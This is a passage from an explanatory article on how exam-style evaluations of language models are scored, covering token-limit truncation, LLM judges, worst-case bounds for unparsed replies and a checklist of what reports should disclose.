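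The researchers tested three Qwen and two DeepSeek models. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 Qwen replies to mathematics problems stopped before giving a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 from DeepSeek. None of the 750 replies to the science exam ARC-Challenge stopped early in this way. When the researchers raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, all five unfinished DeepSeek replies reached an answer, three of them right and two wrong. An ordinary accuracy score would not have distinguished the original five from mathematical mistakes.

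The second layer made an even larger difference. A rule-based scorer gave Qwen 82.9% and DeepSeek 75.0% on the mathematics problems at the lower limit. Three language models then reviewed the answers that the rules had marked wrong. When Yang and Hou gave credit only if all three models accepted an answer, DeepSeek led by 6.9 points.

Yang and Hou caution that the judges reviewed 70 of DeepSeek's 75 failures but only 24 of Qwen's 77. Reviewing the other 53 Qwen failures could have added at most 0.9 points, because 49 of those responses had stopped without a final answer and only the remaining four could have gained credit. A more serious concern is that the judges may have been wrong, since models can share the same mistakes. They marked all 100 control answers correctly, but these may have been easier than the disputed ones.

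### Worst-case bounds

Researchers can show how much the treatment of unparsed replies matters without choosing a rule. If a model gives r right answers to n questions and u of its replies are unparsed, its score must lie between two bounds:

r / n ≤ score ≤ (r + u) / n

Counting every unparsed reply as wrong gives the lower bound, and counting every one as right gives the upper bound. The table shows both bounds for the first attempts in Yanagita and colleagues' study of the Japanese exam, which had 292 questions.

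| Model | Right | Wrong | Unusable | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 227 | 47 | 18 | 227 (77.7%) | 245 (83.9%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 102 | 143 | 47 | 102 (34.9%) | 149 (51.0%) |

GPT-4's lower bound is 78 questions above GPT-3.5's upper bound, so GPT-4 scores higher however the unusable replies are counted. GPT-4 also meets the overall passing standard at its lower bound, while GPT-3.5 misses it even at its upper bound. The size of GPT-4's lead is much less certain and could be anywhere from 78 to 143 questions.

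The bounds don't always show which model scores higher. In the earlier example, Model X would score between 78.4% and 80.4%, and Model Y between 72.3% and 87.3%. Either could be better, and the only way to tell is to read the unparsed replies.

The upper bound is usually too high. Most of GPT-3.5's unusable replies chose no option, so few can have stated the right answer. Reading the unparsed replies would give a narrower range, but the bounds are easy to calculate and don't depend on anyone's judgment.

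Bounds can also apply to a difference between two conditions. *AMEL* (2026) tests whether earlier messages in a conversation influence a model's yes-or-no judgments. To find the most that unparsed replies could change the result, it assigns one answer to those given without earlier messages and the opposite answer to those given with them, then swaps the two answers.

Researchers need separate bounds for each model because parsing failure rates vary widely. In the same study, the program failed to parse 7.1% of 84,088 replies overall, but 28.4% of those from Qwen3 30B, 22.3% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.05% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Bounds based on the overall rate would be far too narrow for the first two models and too wide for the third.

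These bounds don't account for misread replies, which count as parsed. If the physicians in the Japanese study had misread five of GPT-4's 274 usable replies, the possible range would widen from 227–245 to 222–250. A program that extracts answers could misread many more.

### What a report must state

A reader can't interpret an exam score without knowing how the researchers got it. The table lists the minimum a reader needs to know, with an example of why each item matters.

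| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including any system prompt and examples | Models can't follow a format that the prompt leaves unclear |
| Model version, date and route of access | Seven systems averaged 3.4 points more through the API than on the website |
| Token limit, and whether it includes hidden reasoning | A limit can stop a model before it answers |
| Extractor, with its patterns or prompt | Qwen3-32B scored from 15.3% to 68.4% on MMLU-Pro with different rules |
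| Fallback rule | One rule added 21 points to Pixtral's score on MMAD |
| Unparsed share for each model | In *AMEL*, it ranged from 0.05% to 28.4% |
| Strict and lenient scores | MiniMax-M1 scored at most 0.6% on one and 97.2% on the other |
| Hand-checked sample, including replies marked right | Nothing else shows how often the extractor misreads replies |

Researchers should choose which score to report first based on what their paper claims. If they claim that a model has medical knowledge, they should start with the lenient score and show that their extractor doesn't record answers the model didn't give. The strict score should come first if they claim that a hospital's software could use the model's replies.

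Yanagita and colleagues meet most of these requirements. They give the dates, the versions, the number of unusable replies from each model and the scores on the first attempt, and physicians read every reply. But in the abstract they give only the scores after the second attempt and don't mention that they asked again. GPT-3.5's score rose from 34.9% on the first attempt to 42.8% after the second.
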